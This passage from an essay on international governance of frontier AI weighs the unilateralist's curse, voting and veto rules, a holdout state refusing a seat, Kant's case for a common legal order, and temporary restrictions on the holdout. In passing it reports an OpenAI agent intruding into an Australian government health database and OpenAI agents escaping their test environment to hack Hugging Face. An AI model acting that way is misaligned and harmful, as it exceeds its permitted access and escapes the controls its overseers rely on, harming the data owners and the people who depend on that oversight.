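which rises towards certainty as *N* grows. Nobody has to be selfish or careless. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphur, nineteen decide that it would be a mistake, and the twentieth does it anyway because it sincerely expects the benefits to be larger.

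If the five states voted instead, and the system went ahead only if at least three approved, a wrong decision would require at least three states to be wrong at once. The chance of that is about 0.9 percent.

This calculation assumes that the states make mistakes independently, which is optimistic. Governments read the same research and hear from the same companies. If all five relied on the same faulty safety test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of disaster would be 10 percent whether they voted or not.

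The curse is a good argument against letting every state decide for itself, but it doesn't show that every state needs a vote. In the example, a vote among five states already cuts the error from 41 percent to less than 1 percent. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the group could even leave the decision to its tallest member. That would cut the error to 10 percent, though nobody would want such a rule.

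Adding voters helps if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, perhaps because an industry has misled them all in the same way, a majority of five will be wrong 68 percent of the time, and a majority of 193 almost always. So the argument for seating the bystanders has to rest mainly on what they have at stake, unless there is reason to think they judge AI well.

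The same reasoning counts against vetoes. Bostrom and colleagues note that when any one member can block a plan, good plans are blocked too often. If the world needed a limit on AI, and each of 193 states independently had a 1 percent chance of wrongly opposing it, a unanimity rule would defeat the limit 86 percent of the time.

It also counts against some kinds of enforcement. MIRI's draft agreement lets any member attack a project that it credibly believes to be dangerous. If ten members had the weapons to attack, and each independently had a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 40 percent. A coalition that worries about a single reckless developer should worry just as much that one of its own members will attack recklessly.

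The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone. It stresses a concession by Bostrom and his co-authors that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. Many people have done good by ignoring the majority. This is a fair objection to a general rule of deference, but it is weaker for projects that could kill everyone. An inventor who ignores her colleagues and fails has usually wasted her own money, and other people can learn from the failure.

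### A state that refuses its seat

The holdout may be the strongest AI developer, rather than the mid-sized country considered so far, which might accept a seat if offered one. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and that "we won't allow that to happen". In the same speech, reported in Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he called the United States the world leader in AI. In September he had said it was ahead of China "by a lot", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but it would risk little by accepting oversight from the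 Security Council, where it has a veto.

His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave a more principled reason. He told the Security Council in September that the American people's representatives would regulate AI on their behalf. "You should do the same for your people," he said, as quoted in Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026).

That is not a good answer when one country's AI affects people in another. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, the Center on International Cooperation reports. Australia's parliament can make such intrusions a crime, but it cannot send inspectors into a laboratory in California, so Australians' own representatives cannot give them what Kratsios says they should have.

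Trump's wording also goes further than declining a seat, which would leave other states free to make rules for themselves. A state that refuses to allow any global regulation is claiming a veto over what the rest of the world may agree to, and the all-affected principle gives nobody such a veto.

A state that refuses a seat still has a claim to one, because its people still have jobs and lives at stake. The body should still hear from them and consider what they would lose, but their government can no longer fairly complain that it wasn't consulted. In January 1950 the Soviet Union began to boycott the UN Security Council because Taiwan's government held China's seat. That June the Council recommended military help for South Korea, which the Soviet Union would have vetoed. The Soviet government called the decision illegal, but it returned to its seat in August.

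A state can have good reasons to refuse a seat. It may expect to lose every vote by 192 to one, or fear that taking the seat will count as accepting whatever the others decide. The body could address that fear by letting the state speak and vote without treating its presence as consent. The prospect of losing every vote is harder to address, because any state that takes part in a vote may lose.

The larger difficulty is that a coalition may coerce a state because it is weak, even when a stronger state poses more risk. If the leading developer's work carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a mid-sized holdout's carried 0.1 percent, stopping the holdout would reduce the joint risk only from 10.09 percent to 10 percent. The coalition would be stopping the holdout because it was the only one weak enough to coerce. Valentini makes a related point about the International Monetary Fund, which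 mostly supervises weak states that need its money. She thinks strengthening this kind of accountability could be a step away from global democracy.

A coalition would have some peaceful leverage even over the United States. American laboratories depend on chips made in Taiwan, and the most advanced chips require machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, can make. But the United States could retaliate, and Taiwan relies on American protection, so this leverage may be mostly theoretical.

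### Kant on people who cannot avoid each other

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant argues that people who cannot avoid living side by side must enter a common legal order. Even if they are all decent, without a common judge each can only act on what seems right to him when they disagree, and none has any reason to defer to another. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant says that a neighbour threatens me merely by staying outside the law, so I may require him either to join me under common laws or to move away.

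Kant's argument fits frontier AI fairly well. Nobody can move out of range of a project that could kill everyone, and the holdout and the coalition may sincerely disagree about how dangerous it is. The choice Kant describes would become one between accepting a common authority over the work and giving it up.

But the authority has to be common to the coalition and the holdout. Kant's argument would not justify the coalition in forcing the holdout to obey the coalition itself, since that would only replace the holdout's judgement with the coalition's. The two-member council in MIRI's draft would not qualify as a common authority. And if the coalition's members have laboratories of their own, the holdout has an equal right to demand that they submit to the same authority.

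Kant hesitated to apply the argument to states. He wrote that states differ from lawless individuals because each already has its own legal order, and that others may not force it into a larger one. A war to bring a holdout under a shared law might destroy the only law its people have. He also feared that a single world government would become a despotism and then, in a phrase Valentini quotes, "finally lapse into anarchy". So he proposed a league that states would join and leave freely. Yet in the same essay he said that reason calls for a world republic, and that the league is a substitute because states refuse to go further.

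Kant's readers still disagree about his league of states. Jürgen Habermas thought it was inconsistent with Kant's own argument, because an arrangement that states may leave at will and that cannot enforce anything is not a legal order. Pauline Kleingeld reads the league as a first step toward a stronger federation that states would later form by choice. On her reading, the coalition should keep inviting the holdout but may not force it to join.

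Kant's objections seem weaker against a body that deals only with frontier AI, because it would leave the holdout's courts, taxes and elections alone and fall far short of a world government. Still, a body that can send inspectors anywhere and order any data centre to close has considerable power, and it would be unwise to assume that it would never seek more. Kant's argument gives decent support for pressing the holdout to accept inspection and an impartial judge, but little for invading a country that refuses.

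### Restrictions while the body does not exist

An inclusive body might take ten years to negotiate, and the holdout could finish its system in one. The coalition might therefore restrict the holdout's project in the meantime, much as a court can order a builder to stop work until it has heard the case. In England, the person who asks for such an order usually has to promise to pay for any losses the order causes if the case fails. This is close to Nozick's rule that people made safer by a ban should compensate those it disadvantages.

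A temporary restriction must be one that the coalition can undo, such as a halt to chip sales, which rules out an air strike that kills people. Irreversibility also counts in favour of acting early, since nobody can undo an extinction. Delaying the project would still harm patients whom it would have helped.

Open membership is one of several conditions that would make such a restriction easier to defend. Any state should be able to join on the same terms as the founders, as the Fish Stocks Agreement requires for states with a real interest in a fishery, and to vote on the rules it must obey. The founders could then lose control. If all 73 non-members joined and 24 of the original members sided with them, they would have the 97 votes needed to repeal the limit. A coalition that really wants an inclusive body would accept that result.

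The limits should also apply equally to members. This answers the charge of hypocrisy and gives each member a reason to keep the limits no stricter than necessary. Members that keep powerful older systems would also have to share access to them, or the limits would fail Pakistan's test.

Outside review is harder to arrange, because almost every government has an interest in the outcome. The bystanders could choose most of the reviewers, since they have no laboratories to protect, though some of them may depend on the holdout or on a coalition member for trade. The UN's scientific panel on AI could supply the evidence, and has already published an account of how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The reviewers would need the power to end the restriction, because otherwise the coalition could ignore their report.

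Finally, the restriction should expire on a fixed date unless renewed by a vote, so that those who want to keep it have to win that vote. The UN's 1990 sanctions on Iraq had no expiry date, so ending them took a new resolution, which any permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Most of the sanctions lasted until 2003.

It matters who votes on renewing the restriction. If the coalition could renew it alone, it might do so every year out of habit. Suppose instead that the coalition could impose the restriction alone for a year but needed the votes of 129 of the 193 states to renew it. During that year, the coalition would need to persuade nine bystanders to vote for renewal, while the holdout would need to persuade 64 to vote against it. The holdout's quickest way to win those votes might be to open its laboratory to inspectors. It might also stockpile chips and wait for the year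 to end, so the coalition would have to stop chip supplies from the first day.
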